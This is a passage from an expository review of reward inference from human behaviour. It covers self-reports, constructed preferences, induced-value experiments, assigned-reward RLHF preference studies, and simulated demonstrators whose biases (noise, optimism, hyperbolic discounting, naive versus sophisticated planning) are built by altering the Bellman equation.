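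The experts had an hour to train a successful agent, with a bonus for the best, so some of their errors probably came from trying to speed up learning rather than from misdescribing the goal. Still, Booth and colleagues could count the errors only because they had set the goal themselves. If the experts had been writing down their own preferences, the same numbers would have looked like a reasonable description of someone who values drinking.

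### Asking onlookers instead

If people are unreliable about their own preferences, perhaps others can judge them better. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman compared human subjects with an algorithm that infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for plans that change as temptation gets closer. The subjects saw the same choices as the algorithm and were asked what the chooser preferred. Like the algorithm, they explained some choices as departures from what was best for the chooser. For example, someone who sets out for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way may have wanted the café all along.

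Such agreement shows that an algorithm interprets behaviour roughly as people do. This is useful to know, because an assistant that interpreted its users very differently would be frustrating to use. But the agreement does not show that the chooser preferred the café.

Nisbett and Bellows's experiment shows that people can agree closely about what influences a judgment and still be wrong. The experimenters asked a second group, who never saw the applicant's file, how each fact would affect each rating. For liking, this group's average answers correlated at 0.89 with the participants' own reports, which were misleading about the real effects. The two groups agreed because they shared a theory of what makes people likeable. The theory was wrong in this case, and the experimenters knew that only because they had varied the facts themselves.

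In Morris and colleagues' studies, choosers described their own weights better than observers did, even though the observers saw every choice and had a financial incentive to be accurate. If choosers' reports are not good enough to serve as ground truth, observers' guesses are unlikely to be.

### Is there a true reward function to report?

All of this assumes that people have a reward function but struggle to see it or write it down. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for an MIT economics course, covers Nisbett and Wilson's findings alongside research suggesting that preferences shift with arbitrary features of the situation. If they do, there may be no fixed reward function for anyone to report.

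The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

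Random noise would produce occasional reversals in both directions, but the opposite pattern was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people approach the two questions differently. When naming a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. When choosing, they give more weight to the odds. According to the *constructed preference* view that grew out of this work, people often have no stored value to look up, so they build one when asked, and the question affects what they build.

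On a less radical reading, the person has a definite preference between the bets and one of the two procedures distorts it. The distortion could come from pricing, which is the more obvious candidate, or from choosing, if people neglect large prizes when they choose. The answers fit both accounts, for the same reason that behaviour in general fits many combinations of planner and reward. The experiment also doesn't show that *all* preferences are so fluid. People rarely put a price on a bet, and they may have much firmer views about their job or their friends.

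Economists who study public policy face this problem because they want to say which policies make people better off while admitting that people make mistakes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. They also allow the analyst to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They do not need to assume that a true preference lies behind the choices. However, the method may give no answer. If a student fully understands both topics but picks the safe one in the morning and the risky one in the evening, neither counts as better. The method therefore produces only a partial ranking, which is much less information than a number for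 every situation.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more optimistic, arguing in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that people's choices can sometimes reveal both their preferences and their mistakes. Suppose someone who has just seen a fair coin land tails several times accepts worse than even odds to bet on heads. If they care only about money, the bet reveals a false belief about the coin, and an economist can correct for it. But the economist has to assume that they care only about money, because someone who enjoys backing heads after a run of tails would bet the same way.

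Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this whole project in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They think it pictures a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would remain if the faults were removed. They see no good psychological reason to believe this. One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is more prominent. With unlimited attention, self-control and reasoning power, he may still want cake more when it is in front of him, and this would not be an error of reasoning for an economist to correct.

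This objection is strong for the cake but much weaker for the student's deadline. The student misjudged how long the paper would take. On learning this, they would say themselves that they should have started earlier, which makes sense without positing an inner rational agent. Talk of a true reward function is therefore safest when the person is mistaken about a fact. It is least safe when presenting the choice differently would change what the person wants, and they would stand by either answer. If an experimenter scored a learner against one of those answers, the score would depend on how the question happened to be asked. This problem does not arise with a simulated demonstrator, because the program has exactly the reward function that the experimenter gave it.

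### Treating a report as evidence

The best reply to the regress argument is that a learner can get information from a report even if the report isn't ground truth. Booth and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their experts' mistakes, which they see as support for *inverse reward design*. This method treats the reward function someone writes down as evidence about what they want, and infers the goal from it.

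Bayes' rule has room for such observations. If a learner has both behaviour $\xi$ and a report $q$, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other once the reward is given, then

$$P(\theta \mid \xi, q) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta)\,P(q \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The new term, $P(q \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a person with reward parameter $\theta$ would give that report. Suppose that, given the student's dates, the learner assigns equal probability to the student having wanted to finish 16 days early and five days late. The student then says that they wanted to finish early. If 90% of students who wanted to finish early would say so, and 10% of those who wanted to finish late would claim the same, the probability that the student wanted to finish early rises to 90%. But wanting to finish early sounds better, so more of the students who wanted to finish late might claim it.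 If 60% of them would, the probability rises to only 60%.

The regress remains, since someone has to supply those percentages, but it matters less. A rough idea of how often people misreport is enough to make the report useful, and the report is worthless only if both kinds of student are equally likely to say the same thing. Scoring a learner against the report requires more precise percentages. An experimenter who does not know whether the report is 60% or 90% reliable cannot tell whether a learner that disagrees with it has failed.

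Several imperfect measures can do better than one. Suppose an experimenter has three estimates of how large a margin each student wanted: the student's own report, an inference from their dates, and the opinion of a co-author who has discussed the deadline with them. If each estimate is a linear function of the true margin plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to the truth and to one another, the correlations between the measures reveal how good each one is. For the report, the squared correlation with the true margin is

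$$\frac{r_{\text{report, dates}} \times r_{\text{report, co-author}}}{r_{\text{dates, co-author}}}$$

If all three correlations are 0.5, this comes to 0.5, so the report's correlation with the unobserved true margin is about 0.71.

The formula depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If the co-author's opinion comes mostly from what the student told them, the student's report will look better than it is. In the extreme case, the measures may agree only because they share a mistake, like the two groups who agreed about what had made the job applicant likeable. The formula also cannot detect an error that affects everyone equally. If every student overstates the margin by ten days, no correlation changes. Finally, the formula assumes that there is a true margin. If the measures do not converge however carefully the experimenter takes them, some students may never have had a definite margin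 in mind.

An experimenter could test these assumptions by collecting reports and behaviour on tasks where they already know the subjects' goals. The most direct way to do this is to assign the goals.

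## Can people be given a reward function that the experimenter knows?

An experimenter could pay a student to write a report, setting a target of three days before the deadline and deducting money for each day the student misses it by. If the student wants the money, the experimenter knows what margin the student is aiming for. A student who then starts 17 days before the deadline must expect the work to take 14 days, because the other three are the margin. The experimenter knows the reward and has to infer the planner, which reverses the usual problem. Assigned rewards like this are the best reason to doubt that tests of reward inference need simulated demonstrators.

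### Paying people to want something

Economists worked out the conditions for this in the 1970s. They wanted to test theories that predict prices from the values buyers and sellers place on goods, but nobody can observe those values. In *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976), Vernon Smith solved this by having people trade tokens that are worthless in themselves and paying them for the tokens they end up with. Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer \$5 for the first token, \$3 for the second and \$1 for the third, and lets the buyer keep whatever is left after paying the seller. At a price of \$2, the buyer gains \$3 on the first token and \$1 on the second but would lose \$1 on the third, so a buyer who wants money buys two.

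The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the buyer enjoys money. If $R(q)$ is what the experimenter pays the buyer for $q$ tokens, $p$ is the price per token and $U$ is the buyer's utility from money, the buyer chooses $q$ to maximise $U(R(q) - pq)$. As long as $U$ always rises with money, an assumption Smith called *nonsatiation*, the best $q$ is the one that makes $R(q) - pq$ largest, whatever the shape of $U$.

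He added further conditions in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Payment has to depend on what subjects do, in a way they understand (*saliency*). It has to outweigh effort, boredom and their other motives (*dominance*). Each subject should know only their own payments, so that envy and generosity do not affect their choices (*privacy*). Paying the student a flat fee would violate saliency, and deducting ten cents a day would probably violate dominance.

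Nonsatiation is enough for the token market but not for choices between gambles, which depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a subject takes \$4 for certain over an even chance of \$10 or nothing. If dollars are the reward, this is a mistake that costs \$1 on average. But if the subject's $U$ flattens out as the sums grow, the choice may be right by their own reward function. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tried to avoid this problem in 1979 by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize. Someone who handles probabilities correctly should then maximise their overall chance of winning, however they feel about money. But a study of bias can't assume that people handle probabilities correctly, because that is one of the things it needs to test. *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do Even Worse*, a 1999 paper by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim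 Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink, reports that people paid in chances to win were further from risk neutral than people paid in money.

Paying people for performance doesn't seem to remove their biases, so it can still be useful for studying them. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999) and found that payment most often did not change average performance, though it usually made performance less variable. They knew of no replicated study in which higher stakes alone had made violations of rationality disappear.

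### Teaching people a goal

Machine learning researchers often assign people a reward function by explaining it to them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to find out how people compare short clips of behaviour. Their subjects watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the journey. It lost 1 for every other move on ordinary road and 2 for every other move on brick. A coin on a square added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1.

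The researchers avoided the word "reward" and described these numbers as dollars, telling subjects that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. Subjects drove the van through practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then played two rounds on the map used in the study. Next, they saw 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long, and said which clip in each pair they preferred. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers.

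Most work on learning from such comparisons assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the total reward earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by its *regret*, which is how much the van's moves reduced the best total it could still achieve. When moves have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

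where $V$ is the state value from the Bellman equation and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination on ordinary road. The value of that position is 46, since four moves cost 1 each and the fifth earns 50. In one clip, the van drives three squares towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. It ends two moves away, where the value is 49, so the clip's regret is zero. In another clip, the van drives three squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last. The partial return is −2, higher than the first clip's, but the van ends eight moves away, where the value is 43, so the clip's regret is 5. With $\beta = 1$, someone judging by partial return prefers the second clip 73% of the time, while someone judging by regret prefers it less than 1% of the time.

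An experimenter can calculate these predictions for real people only if the reward function is known, because $V$ depends on it. Knox and colleagues scored each model by the average negative log probability it gave to subjects' answers, which measures how well it predicts choices, not how well it recovers the reward. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. After the researchers fitted one number for the scale of the rewards, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57 on held-out answers.

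These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 56%, so neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because a "same" answer counts as half a vote for each clip, and no model can score below 0.69 on one. A third model, which could weight the three terms of the regret formula separately, reached 0.55. It gave the value of the starting state only about half the weight that the regret model does. People therefore seem to consider how good the van's starting position was, but less than they would if they judged purely by regret.

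The researchers then hid the reward function from a learner, had it infer one from the preferences, and measured how much a van following the inferred rewards would earn under the real rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With smaller samples, down to about 18 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data. In the first round, it always led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. Both clips in a pair contained the same number of moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move did not change which clip had the higher total. The answers therefore fit a reward function in which each move earned \$1 as well as one in which each move cost \$1, and a van that earns \$1 per move earns the most by never arriving. The researchers fixed this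 by adding pairs in which one clip ended early. No test on held-out pairs of equal length could have revealed the problem, because the right and wrong reward functions predict the same answers for those pairs.

The evidence that people judge by regret depends on their having adopted the assigned reward function. Regret adds up what each move loses compared with the best available move. The negative of that loss is called the move's *advantage*. So a person who judges by regret under the assigned rewards gives the same answers as one who judges by partial return with each move's advantage as its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to explain why learners that assume partial return often work well anyway. Such a learner treats the advantages as rewards, but if it learns them exactly,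 the best policy stays the same.

This equivalence makes it harder to study human judgement. A subject who liked to see the van get closer to its destination would have a reward function much like the advantages, and would look like someone judging profit by regret. The researchers' comprehension survey asked about the goal, but a subject who ticked "to get to a specific location" as well as "to maximize profit" lost only half a point out of seven, and 4.5 points were enough to pass. The preferences fit both explanations, so the conclusion depends on the teaching having worked.

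### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues followed up with *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which they tried to change how people turn a reward function into preferences. They taught all subjects the rewards, then randomly assigned each one to a group steered towards partial return, regret or neither. In the simplest experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In others, they taught people to calculate these quantities or only reworded the question.

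| What the experimenters changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no statistically significant difference in this game. In a version with tunnels that led to random exits, another question was meant to direct attention to where the van ended up as well as what it earned. That question made people's answers fit the regret model significantly better, although it was meant to promote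 a different model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed in the second game because calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people. The untrained group was also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that model better, but the learner inferred worse reward functions from them than from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the same ambiguity about constant rewards.

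The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, although ten people giving 50 answers each provide weaker evidence than 500 independent answers would. Still, the larger display experiment is evidence against treating the planner as a fixed property of a person. If the display changes how people judge the same clips under the same rewards, a planner estimated from their answers depends partly on the display.

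### Fitting a planner to known rewards

Once the reward function is known, an experimenter can fit the planner much as a learner usually fits the reward. Let $\psi$ stand for whatever numbers describe the planner, such as $\beta$ or a discount factor. The experimenter assigns rewards $r_i$ in several tasks, observes behaviour $\xi_i$ in each, and picks the planner that makes the behaviour most probable:

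$$\hat{\psi} = \arg\max_{\psi} \sum_i \log P(\xi_i \mid r_i, \psi)$$

Shah and colleagues' proposal to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards begins with this step.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) fitted only the reliability parameter $\beta$. Choices alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards, but the experimenter fixes that scale by assigning the rewards. If one option earns two points more than another, someone who picks it 88% of the time has a $\beta$ of 1, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a $\beta$ of 0.5.

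Seven people took part in the user study. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations of how to move through a grid and answered five questions about which of two paths was better. The researchers made the demonstration controls slippery so that demonstrating would be harder than comparing. They then inferred each reward function using a $\beta$ fitted on the other four.

Learning from demonstrations worked better with the fitted $\beta$ than with the common default of 1. Fitting made little difference for comparisons, since people answered them almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then account for how reliable each kind was. The study had only seven participants, so it provides little evidence about how reliable people are in general, but it does show that a single $\beta$ for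 all feedback can be a poor choice even within one small task.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine fitted a model of a more specific kind of error. They assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how their actions affect the world, but that these beliefs may be wrong. In the notation of the MDP, the planner uses its own transition probabilities $\tilde{P}$ instead of the true $P$, as the student with the planning fallacy does. An experimenter who knows what people are trying to achieve can estimate $\tilde{P}$ from their actions.

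Reddy and colleagues had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. They looked for a version of the game's physics in which the players' actions would have been closer to optimal, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game. They built an assistant that worked out where each action would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, and fired the engines to get a similar result in the real one. With this help, people landed more often and crashed less. Hong and colleagues later studied ten people playing the same game.

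The improvement shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A player who knows how fast the spacecraft falls but has slow reactions might press the same buttons as one who thinks it falls slowly. Correcting for a belief that it falls slowly could help both players. To find out whether the method had identified the right bias, the researchers would need players whose beliefs they already knew.

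### What assigning the reward leaves unknown

The main limitation of assigning people a reward function is that the experimenter still can't control how they plan. The cleanest way to measure how much worse reward inference becomes as demonstrators become more short-sighted is to compare demonstrators who differ only in how heavily they discount the future. An experimenter can measure people's discounting and sort them into groups, but the groups may also differ in attention, skill and interest in the task. People told to act short-sightedly may not behave like people who are short-sighted.

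Fitting the planner does not fill this gap, because the experimenter can only find the best planner within the family they thought of. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues gave demonstrators a known bias and then fitted $\beta$ as if the demonstrators were merely noisy. For one extremely short-sighted demonstrator, the noisy model could match the behaviour closely, and the best $\beta$ hardly changed between reward functions. The model looked sound by both measures, yet a learner using it inferred rewards less accurately than one that knew the true bias. The researchers could detect this because they had programmed the demonstrator. With a human demonstrator, they would have had nothing to compare the fitted model against.

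People may also not fully adopt the goal they are given. Knox and colleagues paid their subjects a flat \$5, whatever they answered, and the dollars in the game belonged to the van, so the study did not meet Smith's saliency condition. Subjects may well have adopted the goal anyway, but they had no financial reason to, and someone fond of animals might have considered hitting a sheep worse than losing \$50.

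The researchers dealt with this by excluding people who seemed not to have understood. Of 143 subjects, they removed 58 for low scores on the comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. In the follow-up's experiment on wording, the researchers removed 33 of the 60 subjects. This filtering makes it more likely that the remaining subjects wanted what they were told to want. But a person can also prefer a clip with a collision through carelessness or poor planning, and excluding such people makes the sample look more rational than people are. To exclude only those who had rejected the goal, the researchers would have to separate reward from planner in the discarded answers, and assigning the reward was meant to avoid that problem.

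Even small departures from the assigned goal affect the fitted planner. Suppose the paid student is told to finish three days early but aims for five to be safe. If they expect the work to take 14 days, they start 19 days before the deadline. The experimenter subtracts the assigned three days and concludes that the student expected the work to take 16. Now suppose the student started their own paper, of similar length, 30 days before it was due. A learner that uses the 16-day forecast infers that they wanted to finish 14 days early, when they actually aimed for 16.

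This calculation also assumes that the student forecasts in the same way for both pieces of work. They may be more hopeful about a paper they care about than about a report they are writing for money, or they may plan more carefully when mistakes cost them cash. Smith used *parallelism* for the assumption that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions. Some evidence from reward inference counts against taking this for granted. The regret training did not carry over even from one simple game to another. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the best $\beta$ for an over-optimistic demonstrator varied considerably between reward functions, although it stayed nearly constant for short-sighted demonstrators.

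The fitted value of $\beta$ also depends on the units of the reward. If the reward is in points or dollars, $\beta$ measures how reliably someone notices a difference of one point or one dollar. To apply it to the student's own choices, the learner would have to know how many points a free evening is worth to them, which is part of what it is trying to infer. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of this problem. Their method assumes that an experimenter can "incept" a reward function into someone's head, which they note has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere.

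The claim that human data has no ground truth is therefore too broad. When people act on their own wishes, no one has an independent record of their reward function to score an inference against. An experimenter who assigns the reward does have such a record, but it covers only the assigned task and is accurate only to the extent that people adopt the goal. It doesn't include their biases or what they would have wanted if nobody had told them.

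## How is a simulated demonstrator with a known bias built?

If the demonstrator is a program, the experimenter sets both its reward function and its bias, and so knows both exactly. A program for the student with the planning fallacy needs only three numbers: the margin the student wants ($\theta^* = 16$ days), the time the paper really takes (35 days) and the fraction of that time the student expects it to take (0.4). The simulated student forecasts 14 days of work, starts 30 days before the deadline and finishes five days late. With a fraction of 0.8, the student starts 44 days before the deadline and finishes nine days early. With a fraction of 1, the student finishes 16 days early, as intended.

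For choices that unfold over many steps, the recipe is longer:

1. Choose an environment and a true reward parameter $\theta^*$.
2. Choose a type of bias and its degree.
3. Calculate how valuable each state looks to a demonstrator with that bias, usually by changing the Bellman equation and applying it repeatedly until the values settle.
4. Derive the policy from those values.
5. Run the policy in the environment and record the states and actions.

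The bias affects only the planning. When the program acts, outcomes follow the environment's true probabilities, so a demonstrator that plans as if every evening of writing will go well will still have bad evenings.

Chan and colleagues used this method in small, randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to either of two next states. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward. Each of the three rewards could take four values, which gives 64 possible reward functions. They applied each changed equation until every state's value changed by less than 0.001 in a round, then ran the demonstrator ten times from each of the seven states without a reward. Over 20 environments and 64 reward functions, this comes to 89,600 demonstrations for one setting of one bias.

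A simulated demonstrator can produce more behaviour than anyone could collect from human subjects, but the control it gives the experimenter matters more. People have a mixture of irrationalities, as Chan and colleagues point out, and some of these may still be undiscovered, whereas a program has only the bias that the experimenter gave it. The experimenter can also strengthen the bias while keeping the reward function, the environment and the starting point the same, so that any systematic change in behaviour comes from the bias.

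### Changing one part of the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues chose their biases by going through the Bellman equation and changing one part of it, or of the procedure for solving it, for each of eight biased demonstrators. Their unbiased demonstrator solves the original equation, $V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[r_\theta + \gamma V(s')]$, with the true transition probabilities and $\gamma = 0.99$.

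| Bias | Original part | Replacement | Limiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann (noisy choice) | $\max_a$ | $\mathrm{Boltz}_a^{\beta}$ | $\beta \to \infty$: optimal; $\beta = 0$: random |
| Illusion of control | $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | $P(s' \mid s,a)^n$, rescaled to sum to 1 | $n \to \infty$: certain of the likeliest outcome; $n = 1$: accurate; $n \to 0$: all possible outcomes equally likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | $P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\omega(r_\theta + \gamma V(s'))}$, rescaled to sum to 1 | $\omega \to \infty$: certain of the best outcome; $\omega = 0$: accurate; $\omega \to -\infty$: certain of the worst |
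| Loss aversion ("prospect bias") | $r_\theta$ | $f_c(r_\theta)$ | $c \to \infty$: mainly avoids losses; $c \to 0$: pursues gains and ignores losses |
| Extremal | $r_\theta + \gamma V(s')$ | $\max\{r_\theta,\ (1-\alpha)r_\theta + \alpha V(s')\}$ | $\alpha \to 1$: seeks the best single reward to come; $\alpha \to 0$: seeks immediate reward |
| Lower discount factor | $\gamma$ | a smaller $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ unchanged: optimal; $\gamma \to 0$: seeks immediate reward |
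| Short horizon | apply until the values settle | apply $h$ times | $h \to \infty$: optimal; $h = 1$: seeks immediate reward |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $r_\theta + \gamma V(s')$ | $\dfrac{r_\theta + V(s')}{1 + kV(s')}$ | $k \to 0$: no discounting; larger $k$: stronger preference for rewards now |

The Boltzmann operator is a weighted average of the values $x_i$ of the available actions:

$$\mathrm{Boltz}^{\beta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}}$$

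If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the maximum is 1, but with $\beta = 1$ the average is 0.73 because the demonstrator expects to pick the worse action 27% of the time. The demonstrator then chooses with those probabilities.

The illusion of control and optimism both give the demonstrator false beliefs about the environment, but the errors can go in opposite directions. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of papers, and acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0. An optimistic student with $\omega = 2$ puts the chance of acceptance at 76%. A student with the illusion of control and $n = 2$ puts it at 16%, because squaring the probabilities makes the more likely outcome seem even more likely. Psychologists use "illusion of control" for people's tendency to overestimate their influence over random events. The formula reproduces this tendency when an action usually works, but it makes the student more pessimistic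 when the action usually fails.

For loss aversion, Chan and colleagues took inspiration from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. They transform each reward $r$ into

$$f_c(r) = \log(1+r)\ \text{ for gains } (r \ge 0), \qquad f_c(r) = -c\,\log(1-r)\ \text{ for losses } (r < 0)$$

With $c = 2$, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 counts as −4.8. The logarithm also compresses large gains and losses, so a gain of 100 counts as only 4.6. No value of $c$ removes this compression, so the family contains no unbiased demonstrator. A demonstrator with this bias behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose rewards are $f_c(r)$. Its behavior counts as a bias, rather than a strong dislike of losses, only because the experimenter declared $r$ to be its true reward.

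The extremal demonstrator represents duration neglect, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment instead of its length. Suppose one project offers a single evening worth 10, and another offers three evenings worth 6 each. With $\alpha = 1$, the demonstrator picks the first, even though the second has the higher total. The formula counts only the *best* moment, so a miserable evening won't put the demonstrator off a project that also has a wonderful one. Chan and colleagues cite research on the peak-end rule, under which the last moments matter too, but that research is about how people rate experiences afterwards, and the formula applies to how they plan them.

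Short-sightedness can be simulated with either a low discount factor $\gamma$ or a short planning horizon. Suppose submitting a paper is worth 10 and is 30 evenings away. Its value today is 7.4 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.4 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A demonstrator with the lower discount factor would still work towards the submission if the reward were large enough, but one with a horizon of ten evenings would ignore it, however large the reward, until it was within ten evenings. In one of Chan and colleagues' tests, on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it, a demonstrator with a horizon of five steps headed for a nearby reward of 1, while the unbiased one went around a hole to reach a reward of 4.

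Exact values cannot be computed in larger environments. For a driving simulation with continuous positions and speeds, Chan and colleagues varied the demonstrators' short-sightedness by having them plan only three, five or seven steps ahead.

### Why one diner gives in and another takes a detour

Hyperbolic discounting is supposed to explain why people change their minds as a reward gets closer. As Shah and colleagues describe, people typically prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they sometimes take the \$100 instead of waiting another day. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$, the \$110 is worth 3.44 and the \$100 is worth 3.23 when viewed 30 days in advance, but on the day, the \$110 is worth 55 and the \$100 is worth 100. An exponential discounter never switches, because each day of delay reduces a reward's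 value by the same proportion.

The hyperbolic formula in the table, which Chan and colleagues take from a 2010 paper by William Alexander and Joshua Brown, does not produce this reversal. Applying it repeatedly to a single reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away gives

$$V_d = \frac{R}{1 + dkR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{V_d} = \frac{1}{R} + dk$$

The value falls hyperbolically with delay, but each extra day of waiting adds the same $k$ to $1/V_d$, whether the reward is a day or a month away. The demonstrator therefore always prefers the \$110 if $k$ is below about 0.0009 and always prefers the \$100 if $k$ is above that.

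To change its mind, a demonstrator has to keep track of how far ahead it is looking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this with a delay $d$, the number of steps between the moment of planning and the action under consideration:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\, r_\theta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_{d+1}(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the demonstrator expects to take there. When the demonstrator acts, it sets $d$ to 0 and chooses with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_0(s,a))$. The formula leaves open how it predicts $a'$, and there are two natural answers:

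- A *naive* demonstrator predicts $a'$ using $Q_{d+1}$. It assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now.
- A *sophisticated* demonstrator predicts $a'$ using $Q_0$. It knows that its future self will give full weight to whatever is then immediate.

In Evans and colleagues' code, this comes down to whether the program passes on $d+1$ or 0 when it predicts its next action.

Their example is a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest path to the café passes one branch, and the other branch is slightly closer to the starting point. Suppose a meal at the café is worth 24, a doughnut is worth 10, $k = 1$, and the demonstrators choose without noise. The "corner" in the table below is one step from the doughnut shop on the short route. The distances are made up for illustration.

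| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Steps from the corner | Value at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 4 | 2.00 | – | – |
| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 2.67 | 4 | 4.80 |
| Café by a detour | 10 | 2.18 | – | – |

Alice is naive. At the start, the café by the short route has the highest value, so she sets off for it and expects to arrive. At the corner, the doughnut is worth 5.00 and the café only 4.80, so she buys a doughnut. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the doughnut shop's other branch, which was closer.

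Beth is sophisticated and has the same preferences. She predicts that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.67 to her at the start. The detour to the café is worth 2.18, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the nearest doughnut shop. If the café were worth more than 25, both women would resist the doughnut at the corner, and Beth, knowing this, would take the short route.

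A demonstrator could also have Alice's discount function but stick to its original plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls such a planner *resolute*. It would walk past the doughnuts and reach the café by the short route. The paper proves that resolute, naive and sophisticated planning all coincide with optimal planning when discounting is exponential. With hyperbolic discounting, the same reward function and the same $k$ can produce three different routes, so the experimenter has to specify how the demonstrator plans as well as how steeply it discounts.

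Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, to represent food that is tempting at the door but disappointing afterwards. They also allow demonstrators to have false beliefs about the town. A demonstrator might think a noodle shop is probably open when it is closed, head towards it, and update its belief by Bayes' rule when it sees the sign.

### Demonstrators who are learning or not paying attention

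All of these demonstrators plan in the same way from beginning to end. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulate demonstrators that are still finding out what their actions lead to, like someone using an unfamiliar robot. The demonstrator keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the value of each action, starting at zero, and applies the Boltzmann formula to these estimates. After each run, it moves the estimate for every action it took towards a target:

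$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda\, y_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{V}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

$\hat{V}$ is the demonstrator's current estimate of the next state's value. The demonstrator learns from the rewards it went on to receive when $\lambda = 1$, and from the next reward and $\hat{V}$ when $\lambda = 0$. The more often it has tried an action, the less each new result changes the estimate.

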